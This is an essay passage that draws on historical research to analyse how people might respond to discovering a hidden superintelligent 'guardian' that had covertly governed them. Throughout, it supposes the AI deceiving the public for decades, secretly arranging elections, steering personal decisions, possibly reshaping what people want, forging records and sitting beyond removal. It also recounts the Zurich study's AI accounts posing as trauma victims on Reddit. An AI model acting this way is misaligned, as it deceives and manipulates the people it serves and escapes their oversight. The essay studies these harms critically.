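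Other historians have challenged parts of Peires's account. Timothy Stapleton sees a revolt of ordinary people against their own chiefs. Helen Bradford thinks earlier historians paid too little attention to women and to what the prophecies said about sexual wrongdoing. Peires also argued that Nongqawuse's uncle, who spread her message, had once worked for an Anglican archdeacon and learned Christian ideas about resurrection there. Sheila Boniface Davies considers the evidence that the uncle and the archdeacon's employee were the same man very weak. Much of what historians know comes from officials and missionaries, who had their own reasons for telling the story as they did.

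Military defeat was therefore only one of several causes, and Sarhili ruled land that the British had not yet annexed. Still, the case shows that people who have given up on defeating a power by force may still believe that something else will remove it. A movement under a guardian might teach that the guardian will fall silent once everyone has destroyed their phones and fasted for a month. If it didn't, believers could blame the neighbors who had kept their phones. More failures might then make the movement angrier but no less hopeful, as happened after the first disappointment in 1856.

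Grey got workers and land out of the famine, but a guardian that cares about people would want to prevent a famine, and it could do so by delivering food. But if it took the phones away from a hungry crowd to stop them from destroying equipment they needed for medical help, some believers would see this as proof that the prophecy had frightened it.

### What empires needed from their subjects

Colonial subjects could bargain because empires could not run without them. In a 1972 essay, *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*, the British historian Ronald Robinson argued that European powers were unwilling to spend the money or send the troops needed to govern their colonies alone. They relied on local intermediaries such as chiefs, landlords and merchants, who collected taxes, supplied labor and kept order.

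Each intermediary had to keep two bargains at once, delivering enough to the Europeans to keep their support and protecting his own people well enough to keep their obedience. If a governor demanded too much tax, the villagers might stop obeying the chief, who would then be of no use to the governor. Robinson thought this explained both when empires expanded and when they ended. Europeans often took direct control when their intermediaries failed them, as Britain did in Egypt in 1882, and they had to leave when they ran out of people willing to work with them.

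Anthony Kirk-Greene, a historian and former colonial officer in Nigeria, counted roughly 1,200 administrative officers in Britain's African colonies in the late 1930s in *The Thin White Line* (1980). They governed about 43 million people, or 36,000 per officer. Nigeria had fewer than 400 officers for about 20 million people. There were also European police, doctors and engineers, but most of the people who carried out British orders were Africans.

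This gave Africans leverage even when they could not drive the British out. In southeastern Nigeria in late 1929, thousands of women who feared that the government would tax them surrounded the chiefs it had appointed and attacked the local courts. Police and soldiers killed more than fifty of them. But the government did not tax the women, and it later replaced the system of appointed chiefs. In French West Africa, African railway workers went on strike for five months in 1947 and 1948 to demand the same system of pay and benefits as French staff, and won much of what they wanted.

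Leverage did not protect everyone. German forces killed most of the Herero people in what is now Namibia after 1904, although settlers there needed workers and later complained of a shortage. In Ireland in the 1840s and Ukraine in 1932–33, rulers in London and Moscow kept exporting food while the people who grew it starved. The rulers depended on the harvest, but this did not make them care whether any particular farmer lived.

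Hechter explains the two famines by the incentives of distant rulers, who have a reason to govern a region well if doing so brings economic growth, or if the region is valuable and could credibly threaten to break away. Britain no longer feared a French invasion of Ireland by the 1840s, so it had less reason to keep the Irish content. The explanation fits Ukraine less well, because Stalin did fear losing it, and Hechter allows that this fear might have made his policy harsher. Rulers who feel threatened can respond with concessions or punishment, and people who make the threat can't be sure which they will get.

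### Leverage over a ruler that needs nothing

A guardian that needs no labor, taxes or officials would not care about a strike in the way a colonial governor did. But it might care about the strikers. A simple formula separates these two kinds of leverage. A ruler grants a concession if

W + aG > K

W is the loss people can inflict on the ruler by withholding cooperation until they get the concession. G is how much the ruler thinks the concession would benefit the people, and a is the weight the ruler gives to that benefit. K is what the ruler expects to lose by conceding. For a guardian, K would mostly be the harm it expects if people decide badly.

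Suppose fishermen demand a binding vote on quotas, and K is 20 points for either ruler. The governor weights the fishermen's welfare at 0.1, and the guardian weights it at 1.

| | W | aG | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor, no strike, thinks they would gain 30 | 0 | 3 | 3 < 20, he refuses |
| Governor, strike, thinks they would gain 30 | 25 | 3 | 28 > 20, he concedes |
| Guardian that thinks they would gain 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 > 20, it concedes |
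| Guardian that thinks they would gain 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 < 20, it refuses |

The fishermen can force the governor to concede, but they can influence the guardian only by convincing it that they are right about what is good for them. If it thinks they overrate the pleasure of voting, they have nothing to withhold that would change its mind, and it could refuse them every year while sincerely trying to help them.

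Protest could help the fishermen by showing how much they care, for example if they gave up a month's catch to march on the capital. However, a superintelligence might have predicted this and taken their feelings into account when it first considered their demand. It would then learn nothing new from the march. It might also grant some demands before anyone protests, because it foresees how unhappy a refusal would make people. People could therefore influence the guardian and never find out.

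People could also make refusal more harmful by hurting themselves. If refusing the vote would lead some fishermen to starve themselves, granting it would save their lives as well as give them a say. Hunger strikes work only against rulers who would rather not let the strikers die. British suffragettes used them in prison from July 1909. The government released the first hunger strikers early, but that September it began force-feeding others. A 1913 law known as the Cat and Mouse Act let it release weakened prisoners and rearrest them once they had recovered.

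A caring guardian would be more vulnerable to hunger strikes than Britain was, but it would have better ways of defeating them, perhaps including a drug that restores appetite. It might also refuse on principle to give in, because a successful strike would lead to others, and some people would die before it could respond.

If a guardian cared about what people want, and not only about how well their lives go, it would have a reason to grant the vote even if it expected the fishermen to set poor quotas. But many people would want it gone, and it would have to weigh that wish against the wishes of everyone who depends on it. It could also satisfy people by changing what they want, which would take much less effort than sharing power. People could hardly bargain with a ruler that did this, because they might believe they had won.

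Some of the older leverage could survive if the guardian governed through human politicians. Before the discovery, these politicians could not bargain with it because they didn't know they were working for it. Afterward, a fisheries minister could refuse to sign a quota order unless the guardian let fishermen vote on it. If Henrik and his neighbors would obey her more readily than a machine, the guardian might agree. But it would not need her as much as a colonial governor needed his chiefs, since a machine could issue the order instead.

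## What the discovery of concealment adds

Colonial subjects usually knew that foreigners ruled them, even if they seldom met one. People who discovered a hidden guardian would object to both its rule and its concealment, and the concealment might anger them more. There are few good historical tests of this, because most rulers who tried to hide their rule did so badly or hid only part of what they did.

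### Britain's veiled protectorate in Egypt

British troops occupied Egypt in 1882 after defeating Ahmed Urabi, an army officer who had challenged the Khedive, Egypt's ruler, and European control of the country's finances. Formally, Egypt remained a self-governing province of the Ottoman Empire, the Khedive kept his own ministers, and Britain's chief representative, the future Lord Cromer, was only an agent and consul-general. But British advisers worked inside the ministries, and in January 1884 the British foreign secretary wrote that Egyptian ministers must follow British advice or lose their posts. The Egyptian prime minister resigned that month rather than obey a British demand to give up the Sudan.

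Alfred Milner, a British official who had worked in Egypt's finance ministry, called this a "veiled protectorate" in an 1892 book. Britain kept up the pretense largely for the sake of France and the Ottoman sultan, who objected to the occupation. Few politically aware Egyptians believed it, since they could see British soldiers in Cairo and read open arguments in their newspapers about when the British would leave. In 1893 the young Khedive Abbas II chose a prime minister without consulting Cromer. Cromer made him back down, and the quarrel made Abbas popular.

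Egyptians had little to discover, so their anger followed other events. In 1906, British officers shooting pigeons near the village of Denshawai got into a fight with the villagers, and one officer died. A special court had four villagers hanged and others flogged, which outraged people in Egypt and embarrassed Britain. In December 1914, at war with the Ottomans, Britain dropped the pretense and declared a protectorate. In March 1919, after years of wartime requisitions and forced labor, Britain deported the nationalist leader Saad Zaghlul, and Egyptians revolted.

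In the declaration of 1914, Britain officially admitted that it ruled Egypt. This caused no uprising by itself, partly because martial law kept people off the streets, but also because Egyptians already knew it. People might likewise be less shocked by proof of a guardian if many of them had suspected it for years. Suspicion would have spread less easily than in Egypt, though, because people would have had no visible evidence like the British soldiers to point to.

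The pretense was still useful. An Egyptian minister could tell his family that he worked for the Khedive, and villagers dealt mostly with Egyptian officials. A politician who had unknowingly carried out a guardian's plans for ten years would lose that excuse once the guardian was discovered, and she would have to decide whether to keep serving something she had never agreed to serve.

### Censorship in occupied Japan

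The US-led Allied occupation of Japan governed openly but hid its censorship. It abolished Japan's wartime restrictions on speech and promised a free press, but it also had its own censors. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center reports that their unit, the Civil Censorship Detachment, arrived in Yokohama on September 1, 1945, and that the occupation's rules bound the Japanese media for four years.

Some of those rules were public. Under the press code, newspapers were not to distort stories by leaving out pertinent facts, which sounds like ordinary advice to journalists. The University of Maryland Libraries' *Unheard Voices* explains that the censors also worked from lists of banned topics, including the black market and relationships between American soldiers and Japanese women. They also banned mention of the censorship itself. Japan's earlier censors had often let publishers mark a cut with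 a row of Xs, so readers could see that something was missing, but the Americans made publishers close the gaps.

According to MITH, a digital humanities institute in Maryland, the censorship supported an effort to turn the Japanese away from militarism and toward peace and democracy. By their own account, the occupiers were deceiving the Japanese public for its own good.

Many people knew about the censorship anyway. Editors and writers dealt with the censors directly, thousands of Japanese employees read mail and manuscripts for them, and anyone who received an opened letter could see the censor's tape on the envelope. But people who only read the newspaper could not tell which articles the censors had changed. Most people learned the details only after the occupation ended in 1952, if at all.

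The lists also forbade criticizing the Americans' role in writing Japan's new constitution. General Douglas MacArthur's staff had drafted it in about a week in February 1946, and the Japanese government presented it as its own. Once people could discuss this freely, conservatives who wanted a different constitution made its foreign origin one of their main complaints. But Japan did not change a word of it for at least seventy years after the occupation. Many Japanese had come to value its ban on war and presumably cared more about that than about who wrote it. People might similarly keep a peace treaty after learning that a guardian had arranged it.

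The best-known attack on the censorship came decades later from Jun Etō, a literary critic who had studied the censors' records in the United States. *Closed linguistic space* (Etō, 2020), first published in Japanese in 1989, documents how the Americans planned and enforced the censorship. In the book, which includes a chapter titled "An Invisible Cage", Etō also argues that the censorship reshaped how the Japanese think and that its harmful influence persists. As evidence he points to the postwar constitution and to the widespread belief that the Tokyo Trials, in which the Allies convicted Japan's wartime leaders, were valid.

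Etō's argument appealed to many Japanese conservatives, but it caused no general uproar. The censorship had ended forty years earlier, and no censors were left to dismiss. His claim that it had shaped Japanese minds is also hard to test. If a woman thought in 1989 that the Tokyo Trials were fair, Etō could attribute her opinion to the censorship. She might have formed it by reading both sides in a free press, but she could not prove that the censorship had played no part. People living under a guardian could accuse each other of holding views it had planted, and they might never settle the dispute.

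### Learning what the social credit system can do

China's social credit system allows a more direct test, because researchers could tell only some people about its hidden side. By 2018, 43 city governments were testing programs that rewarded or punished residents according to how trustworthy they seemed. Someone with a bad record might lose access to trains, loans or government jobs. At least ten local governments had rules for punishing petitioners and protesters through these programs, but state media hardly mentioned this.

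*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) reports an experiment with 750 students at three elite Chinese universities. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions describes it in *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*. Some students read about China's social credit system punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident, some about it punishing a citizen who had criticized the government, and some about both. A control group read about neither.

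Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning that the system could be used to punish critics lowered it by 12 percent, to roughly 6.6, so the average student still supported the system. The drop was larger among students who got their news only from state media, perhaps because they were more surprised. Some students may have been afraid to say what they thought, even in a survey.

Reading about the drunk driver did not raise support. The students had probably heard many similar stories, since only 2.8 percent of about 650 state media reports on the system were negative. By contrast, if a hidden guardian had stopped a pandemic, nobody would have known, so learning this might improve people's opinion of it.

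Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, also found that support fell when Chinese respondents read about the system as Western media describe it and learned that it monitors social behavior. But all these people already knew that the system existed and who ran it. Learning about a hidden use of a public system is a smaller surprise than finding out that their government had never been in charge.

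It may also matter that the hidden guardian is a machine. In *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, Xu (2020) ran an experiment with more than 500 Chinese students and argues that digital surveillance damages a government's legitimacy less than human informers do, because no person intrudes into people's private lives. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation. People might therefore feel less violated if a guardian had read their messages than if a neighbor had, and they could go on trusting their neighbors.

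### Whether good aims excuse covert influence

A nudge is a change in how choices are presented that steers people without removing any option. A cafeteria can nudge customers by moving the potato chips to a back shelf, and many will eat fewer chips without noticing why. Studies of nudges can show whether people mind covert influence when they share its goal.

Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, asked 2,775 people in the United States and Canada how they would feel about an employer or credit card company that helped them make better decisions. In one scenario, some read about a cafeteria that made unhealthy food harder to reach, and others about one that clearly displayed the nutritional content of all its food. Respondents liked the open method better for eating, shopping, exercise and investing, but not for productivity at work.

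The preference for openness was mild. For eating, the open program averaged 6.81 on a nine-point scale and the covert one 6.33, so people leaned toward both. Half of those who read about a covert program thought it worked more on their conscious thinking than on their subconscious. The researchers left out people who made this mistake or the opposite one. When they included everyone, the preference was clear in only three of the five scenarios.

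Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, separated the aim from the method more cleanly. They asked students in Germany, Israel and the United States to imagine that the government wanted people to eat better at work. The government could require cafeterias either to put green labels on healthy food or to play background music that leads people to avoid unhealthy food without realizing it.

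| Share of students who | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the goal of eating less unhealthy food | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| Disliked the labels | 6% | 0% | 4% |
| Disliked the music | 35% | 45% | 31% |
| Preferred labels even if they worked less well than music | 61% | 67% | 55% |

Almost everyone shared the goal, but at least about a third of the students in each country disliked the covert method, and most would have given up some of the benefit to avoid it. Even among students who did not oppose the music, about half worried about manipulation. Opposition was weaker when an employer rather than the government chose the music, particularly in Israel and the United States. Students may have felt that they could always leave a job, an option people would not have with a guardian that cannot be removed.

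Another of their experiments concerned a savings plan that automatically set aside 8 percent of an employee's salary. In Germany, 74 percent of students said they would join if it were up to them. When the government enrolled them and let them leave, only about half said they would stay. Some of them apparently gave up a plan they would have liked because someone else had chosen it, which fits the theory of reactance. Arad and Rubinstein note that an earlier study by Loewenstein and others found no such effect when researchers told people about a default.

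Still, most people accept mild steering for a good cause. *Do Europeans like nudges?* describes a survey of 952 people in Sweden and the United States in which strong majorities supported many kinds of nudges. Arad and Rubinstein add that most respondents also found the nudges intrusive.

The stakes in these studies were a better lunch or a larger savings account. People would probably accept much more manipulation to prevent a nuclear war, but they might also object more strongly to a guardian that arranged elections than to a cafeteria that played music. The researchers also had to describe the covert methods in order to ask about them, so no participant discovered afterward that they had been secretly influenced for years.

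### The Reddit experiment

In 2025, members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, found out afterward that AI accounts had been commenting there. Researchers at the University of Zurich had used the accounts to study how well AI could change people's minds. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months. Users who change their minds can award a symbol called a delta, and the AI accounts received 137, about one for every 13 comments.

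The researchers did not disclose that an AI wrote the comments, although the forum's rules required them to. On some accounts, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Dataconomy (2025) reports that no member flagged these accounts as suspicious. The researchers told the moderators only after collecting the data.

The moderators called the study psychological manipulation, and Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers replied that the topic was important enough to society that they had to do the study even if it broke the rules. This convinced few critics. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler calling the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she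 had ever seen. The researchers eventually chose not to publish their results.

The moderators also said the deception had been unnecessary. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), they pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using data from the same forum without experimenting on people who had not consented. A guardian would face the same objection, that preventing wars does not excuse its secrecy if it could have prevented them just as well while ruling openly.

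This was a strong reaction to a few arguments on a website, which suggests that people would be furious with a guardian that had misled everyone for decades. But these critics had someone to blame and could act against them. Reddit suspended the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers gave up their paper within days. The people journalists quoted were also moderators, executives and ethicists, while most of the forum's millions of members said nothing. The false stories may have angered people more than the concealed AI did. A bot that made the same arguments without pretending to be a rape victim might have caused much less trouble.

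### Doubt about past choices

A Reddit user who changed her mind because of one of these comments could reread it. Any good argument in it is still good even though an AI wrote it, but she should give no weight to an experience that never happened. Because she knows which comment influenced her, she can correct her opinion.

People who discovered a guardian might have no such record. Suppose a woman learns that the guardian influenced 5 percent of people's important decisions, but she has no way to tell which ones. Any single decision she made was probably free of its influence. But if she has made 40 important decisions, and the guardian's choices were independent, the chance that it influenced none of them is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13 percent. She can be fairly sure that it steered her at least once, perhaps when she chose a job or a husband.

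She would probably suspect the decisions that mattered most, since a guardian would have had more reason to influence those. But even if it influenced a decision, she might have made the same one anyway. For example, she might have become a nurse without seeing the advertisement it showed her for a nursing course. In Felsen and colleagues' study, people who thought a program worked on their conscious thinking expected their choices to be more authentic. This suggests she might be less troubled to learn that the guardian had shown her honest information about nursing than to learn that it had influenced her mood.

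From 1992, Germany let people read the files that the Stasi, the East German secret police, had kept on them. The Stasi had secretly damaged some critics' careers and friendships, and readers could find that it had partly caused a failure they had blamed on themselves. The activist Vera Wollenberger learned that her husband had informed on her, and divorced him. Many people never asked to see their files, and some of them must have preferred not to know.

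A guardian could let people read similar files. A file could reassure someone the guardian had left alone, but it could also ruin a happy marriage by revealing that the guardian had arranged the first date. People without files could still believe whatever suited them about the guardian's role, as when a businessman blames it for his bankruptcy but takes credit for his earlier success.

Political choices would be even harder to sort out. Henrik knows that the guardian arranged the election in which he campaigned for the loser. The winner's supporters would learn that their victory was not real either, and a party that had governed for years might wonder whether it had ever won honestly. Some people might lose interest in all elections, even free ones that the guardian allowed after the discovery. Others might care more about the next one if they could believe that nobody had arranged it.

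### Blame for the disasters a guardian allowed

After the discovery, people who had seen an earthquake as nobody's fault would know that something powerful had been watching and had not warned them. No government has been in this position, but many believers think God is. Research on anger toward God may help predict how people would blame a guardian for harms it permitted.

*Anger toward God* (Exline et al., 2011) reported five studies of Americans, including undergraduates, bereaved people and cancer survivors. Anger toward God had much the same predictors as anger toward other people. People were angrier if they held God responsible for severe harm, thought God had meant to be cruel, or could find no meaning in what had happened. *Anger Toward God as a Spiritual Struggle* (Exline, 2013) reports that about two-thirds of Americans in one large survey said they sometimes felt angry at God,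 and that about half of people reported some negative feelings toward God when they thought about a particular bad event, such as an illness or a death.

Case Western Reserve University describes a study of 147 people with a relative in home hospice care. More than four in ten felt at least some anger toward God, and the anger was greater when the relative was suffering more. In *Lived experiences of young adults facing a recent diagnosis of cancer*, one participant asked God, "Don't you have the power?", which shows how closely this anger can depend on believing that God could help. The same question would be much easier to ask a guardian that had published a list of its abilities.

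These figures count mild anger as well as rage, and positive feelings toward God were more common than anger. In Live Science's *At God We Rage*, Exline said that people can be angry at God and still love or respect God. She told HealthDay that the anger is generally brief. People who could not let go of it often had poorer mental and physical health, though poor health may also make it harder to let go.

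Anger at a guardian could last longer than anger at God. Believers may trust that God had a reason no human can understand, or that they will see the dead again, and some think it is wrong to be angry at God. In the hospice study, less religious people reported more anger toward God, perhaps because they had fewer such beliefs to rely on. A guardian could explain itself but could not promise an afterlife, and few people would feel guilty about hating it. But nobody thinks a guardian is all-powerful, so people could accept that it had not known about a tumor or had no cure for it.

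More than a billion people die worldwide in twenty years, so nearly everyone would have lost somebody while the guardian was ruling and could have a grievance against it. It could not have saved most of those who died, but every family could ask whether it could have saved theirs, and the guardian would have to answer yes to some of them. Families would know whom they had lost, in a flood for example, but most of the people the guardian saved wouldn't know it had saved them. A mother would have no idea that her son would otherwise have died in a war that never started.

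Secrecy would make these accusations worse, because the guardian may have let some disasters happen to stay hidden. If it had warned every city before every earthquake, people would have worked out that something was helping them. Winston Churchill has been accused of a similar choice. In 1974 a book revealed that British codebreakers had read secret German messages during the Second World War. It also claimed that Churchill knew from these messages that German planes would bomb Coventry in November 1940, and let the attack happen to protect the secret. Historians have found good evidence against this claim, but people still repeat it. People would tell similar stories about the guardian and thousands of disasters, and some of those stories might be true.

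### Whether a good record and full disclosure could restore trust

The guardian could defend itself by publishing everything it had done, apologizing and explaining why it had kept quiet. It might argue that people would have fought it if they had known, and that it then could not have prevented wars that would have killed millions.

Some people would accept the concealment. The Japanese kept their constitution even though censors had concealed that Americans wrote it, and most British people admired the wartime codebreakers rather than resenting their silence. But the codebreakers hid their work mainly from an enemy and never controlled British elections. Voters could still remove the government, as they did in July 1945.

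People would also have reason to doubt the guardian's explanation. If it deceived them for their own good before, it might do so again whenever it thought the truth would hurt them. The more sincerely it believes its secrecy was justified, the more reason they have to doubt what it says now. If it admitted the secrecy was wrong, they would have less reason to expect further secrecy, but it could say this without meaning it.

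Suppose Henrik thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the guardian has stopped deceiving people. In June, it publishes records that make it look bad, including those about the cannery. He thinks an honest guardian would certainly do this, and a dishonest one would do it only 20 percent of the time. His estimate that the guardian is honest should rise to about 83 percent. But a superintelligence would know that damaging admissions are convincing. If Henrik thinks a dishonest guardian would make them 90 percent of the time, the same records should raise his estimate only to about 53 percent.

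In Henrik's actual year, the guardian left it to a journalist to reveal what had happened to the cannery, so he would have good reason to think it had hidden other things too. The guardian could lose a great deal of trust by failing to tell people before a journalist does, even if telling them might not earn it much.

A laboratory experiment reported in 2006 by the management researcher Maurice Schweitzer and two colleagues suggests how hard that loss might be to repair. In the experiment, people played a game in which they repeatedly decided whether to trust a partner with money. If the partner kept the money at first, several rounds of fair behavior restored people's trust, but if the partner had also deceived them, their trust never fully recovered, even after an apology and a run of fair behavior. The game lasted only a few rounds, though, while a guardian would have decades to rebuild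 trust.

People could also trust the guardian in some ways and not in others. After thirty years without a major war, they could reasonably expect it to prevent the next one, but they would have less reason to believe its account of how it had done so. Similarly, a patient who learns that her surgeon lied to her about a risk can still rely on his skill, but she will want another doctor to read her scans.

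An independent second opinion on the guardian's claims would be hard to find. Investigators could compare its records with old documents and the memories of people who were there. This might catch careless lies, but a superintelligence able to steer the world unnoticed could presumably forge a consistent archive. Investigators would do better to check what the guardian did next. Arad and Rubinstein recommend that governments tell people when they are influencing them and stay out of matters on which the public disagrees. If the guardian announced its plans and people could see that it kept to them, they would have at least some evidence that did not depend on its account of the past.

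Because the guardian cannot be removed, an honest confession is easier for it to make but less convincing. A president who admits to rigging an election may go to prison, so people have some reason to believe him. A guardian that nobody can remove or punish can admit to anything without losing power. It would have little need to lie to protect itself, but it might still lie to keep people happy, which is why the protector god hid.

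## Whether outward acceptance shows private belief or consent

People might hide their real opinions from the guardian. Suppose that ten years after the discovery, nobody protests anymore, and 80 percent of adults tell pollsters that the guardian has a right to rule. Some of them may mean it. Others may be tired of the question, or may say what they think the guardian or the pollster wants to hear. Even if they all mean it, their acceptance might not give the guardian any right to rule them.

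### Private and public opinions

Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for expressing a view in public that differs from the one a person holds in private. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he explains that honesty may get a person into trouble with others, while pretending makes her feel untrue to herself. The trouble she risks depends on how many people already agree with her openly. A critic may therefore keep quiet for years and then speak up within days of her neighbors doing so.

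In Kuran's view, Eastern Europeans who hid their dislike of their governments before 1989 misled one another as well as the police. Hardly anybody protested, so the governments looked invincible even though many people despised them. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he mentions that Lenin told an audience only weeks before the revolution of February 1917 that he would not live to see it. Kuran also counts Brexit and Donald Trump's election among the surprises that preference falsification helps explain. Voters did not risk prison by telling pollsters how they meant to vote, so disapproval alone may be enough to make some people hide their views.

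That disapproval could also lead people to hide their support for a guardian. In the first months of anger, a woman whose son it saved might not dare tell her friends she is grateful. Henrik caught himself praising its management of the fisheries to a colleague in October, but he probably wouldn't have repeated this at the December protest. Polls could therefore overstate people's anger during the protests and their approval ten years later.

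Kuran thinks that preference falsification can eventually change private opinions too. If nobody criticizes an institution aloud, people stop hearing the arguments against it, and their children may never hear them at all. He uses this to help explain why India's caste system lasted so long. The grandchildren of people who only pretended to accept the guardian might accept it sincerely, because they had never heard the arguments against it.

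### What people say among themselves

James Scott criticized Gaventa for overlooking hidden resistance. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he calls the open exchanges between subordinates and the powerful the public transcript, and what subordinates say when the powerful cannot hear them the hidden transcript.

One of his examples comes from Mary Livermore, a white governess on a plantation in the American South. She described a quiet, deferential cook named Aggy, who watched her master beat her daughter and could do nothing. As soon as he left the kitchen, Aggy told Livermore that a day was coming when white people's blood would run like a river. If asked that morning, the master might well have said that Aggy was content.

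Scott doubted that subordinates often believe what their rulers say about them, but he allowed two exceptions. People may accept a hierarchy if they can expect to rise in it, as young men can where power goes to the old. They may also accept it if their rulers isolate them and watch them so closely that they can never criticize it together.

Nobody could hope to become the guardian. It might watch people very closely, but it would have no need to isolate them, and a family could still complain about it over dinner, even knowing it might be listening. Scott's cases don't show whether families would complain under those conditions, because slaveholders and landlords punished what they overheard.

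### How a list experiment works

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many people hold an opinion without learning which people do. The best-known method is the list experiment, covered in EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists.

Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 adults into two equal groups. They show the first group three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and ask how many are true, but not which. The second group gets the same three statements plus "The guardian has a right to rule". If the first group's average is 1.50 and the second group's is 1.95, the extra 0.45 must come from the added statement, so about 45 percent of people agree with it. If 80 percent say they agree when asked directly, about 35 percent of people are presumably pretending.

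This works only if people count honestly and if the added statement doesn't change how they answer the other three. It also fails to protect someone who agrees with all four, since an answer of "four" reveals that she agrees with the added statement. Researchers therefore try to choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

The protection also makes the estimate less precise. In this example, the 45 percent estimate would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, compared with under 2 points if all 2,000 people answered a direct question. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that direct questions are typically off by less than 10 points. A list experiment of ordinary size can therefore easily miss falsification of that size, though it would detect a gap of 35 points.

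EGAP's guide also describes endorsement experiments, which researchers have used to measure support for militant groups. Researchers could ask people to rate a plan for a new railway and tell half of them that the guardian favors it. If that half rated the plan lower than the others did, this would suggest hostility to the guardian without anyone having to admit it. But the experiment would measure how people feel about the guardian, not whether they think it has the right to rule.

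### Hong Kong after the National Security Law

On June 30, 2020, after a year of large protests in Hong Kong, China's legislature enacted a national security law for the city. The law took effect the same day and allows sentences of up to life in prison. Researchers had surveyed residents before the law and could survey them again afterward.

At first, many people still told pollsters what they thought. In a poll for Reuters that August, nearly 60 percent opposed the law and slightly more than 31 percent supported it (Taipei Times, 2020). People were already more careful on social media. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022) compared more than 7 million tweets by Hong Kong users with 8 million by a control group and found that the Hong Kong users spoke less about politically sensitive topics after the law. Pollsters usually promise anonymity, whereas police can find a tweet years after it was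 posted if it is still online.

For *Does repression undermine opposition demands?* (2021), Tetsuro Kobayashi and two colleagues ran similar conjoint experiments before and after the law. In these experiments, people choose between randomly assembled packages of demands. Their choices together show how much each demand matters to them, but a single choice reveals little about the person who made it. Support for the protesters' demands stayed largely stable, although people moderated them somewhat. Many of the people silenced by the law had evidently not changed their minds.

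*Political sensitivity bias in autocratizing Hong Kong* (2022), by two of the same researchers, compared the same people's answers before and after the law. Pro-democracy respondents were more likely to drop out of the panel. Some who stayed gave false answers about sensitive things they had done. Pro-democracy moderates were more likely than committed activists to falsify their preferences, perhaps because the activists found it harder to pretend.

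Public opinion can seem to shift when people drop out of a survey. Suppose 600 of 1,000 panel members support a protest movement and 400 oppose it. If 30 percent of the supporters and 10 percent of the opponents leave, 420 supporters and 360 opponents remain. Support seems to have fallen from 60 to 54 percent, though nobody has changed their mind. Similarly, many of the people who hated a guardian most might refuse to talk about it.

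Researchers used list experiments with university students in Hong Kong before the law. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) reanalyzes the results. By simple subtraction, an estimated 52 percent of the students supported independence for Hong Kong, 39 percent supported violence in pursuit of its political rights, and about 6 percent viewed the Chinese Communist Party favorably. The margins of error were about 10 points, so the last figure could easily be zero.

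The paper also tested whether the answers fit the method's assumptions. The answers about violence did, but answers to a milder question, whether students considered themselves Hong Kongese, did not fit any version of the model. Researchers therefore can't assume that a list experiment will work just because the question seems harmless.

Indirect questions don't always uncover a hostile majority. In the 2018 World Values Survey, 94.6 percent of Chinese respondents said they had a great deal or quite a lot of trust in their national government. *Making the List* discusses list experiments, which check such answers indirectly. They suggest that people overstate their trust in the central government, but that most do trust it. One experiment, published in 2016, found only 4 percentage points more distrust than direct questions had. If 80 percent of people said they accepted a guardian, we shouldn't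 assume that all of them were lying or that all of them were sincere.

### An observer that punishes nobody

People in Hong Kong and China can go to prison for what they say, whereas a guardian might observe far more than any police force without acting against anyone. A theory from Blair and colleagues is useful for thinking about how people would behave. It proposes that someone hides an opinion if she has a particular person or group in mind, thinks they could learn her answer, thinks they want a different answer, and expects to suffer if she doesn't give the one they want.

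A guardian could learn almost any answer, but it would not punish anyone for an unwelcome one. If people were sure of this, they would have little reason to lie to it. They might even be more open with it than with each other, since they would not gain much by hiding a grudge from something that had read all their messages.

But people might not trust the guardian's tolerance. It deceived them for decades, so it could be lying, or it could change its mind in twenty years and still have the recordings. *Reticence or Theatrics?* (2025), a thesis from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, found that people reported more trust in local authorities and fewer conflicts with them when grassroots officials were present at a survey. The author attributes this to fear of sanctions, real or imagined. The evidence for that explanation is thin, because it comes partly from AI simulations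 of respondents and partly from tests on about 100 people. If the explanation is right, though, people would hide their views even if they only imagined that the guardian might punish them.

Others might flatter the guardian to get rewards. Henrik disapproves of its rule but writes polite quota applications, without knowing whether politeness helps. People could also have reason to exaggerate their anger. If the guardian grants concessions to unhappy people, a town that wants a new hospital may do better by complaining bitterly than by admitting it is fairly satisfied.

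Neighbors would also be watching, and they could shun someone who praised the guardian or who kept attacking it after everyone else had stopped. Even if the guardian punished nobody, this social pressure would remain unless the guardian also kept people's opinions private from one another.

A list experiment might not help much under these conditions. It protects respondents by having them report only how many statements on a list are true of them, not which ones. But a guardian that already knew the answers to the ordinary statements, such as whether someone owns a bicycle, could work out the answer to the sensitive one from the total. People who feared the guardian would still have a reason to lie. The guardian would probably know public opinion better than any pollster could, and it could publish the true figure, but people would have no independent way to check it.

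### Submission and belief

Even if researchers could establish that people were not secretly planning to resist, they would still not know whether people thought the guardian had a right to rule. In *Economy and Society*, the German sociologist Max Weber lists several reasons why people obey a ruler without believing he has that right. They may fake loyalty because it is useful, obey out of material self-interest, or submit from weakness and helplessness "because there is no acceptable alternative".

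People would have no alternative to a guardian they couldn't remove, so their obedience would reveal very little about whether they privately supported it or consented to it. Obeying a government they could vote out at least suggests that they don't object to it strongly enough to replace it.

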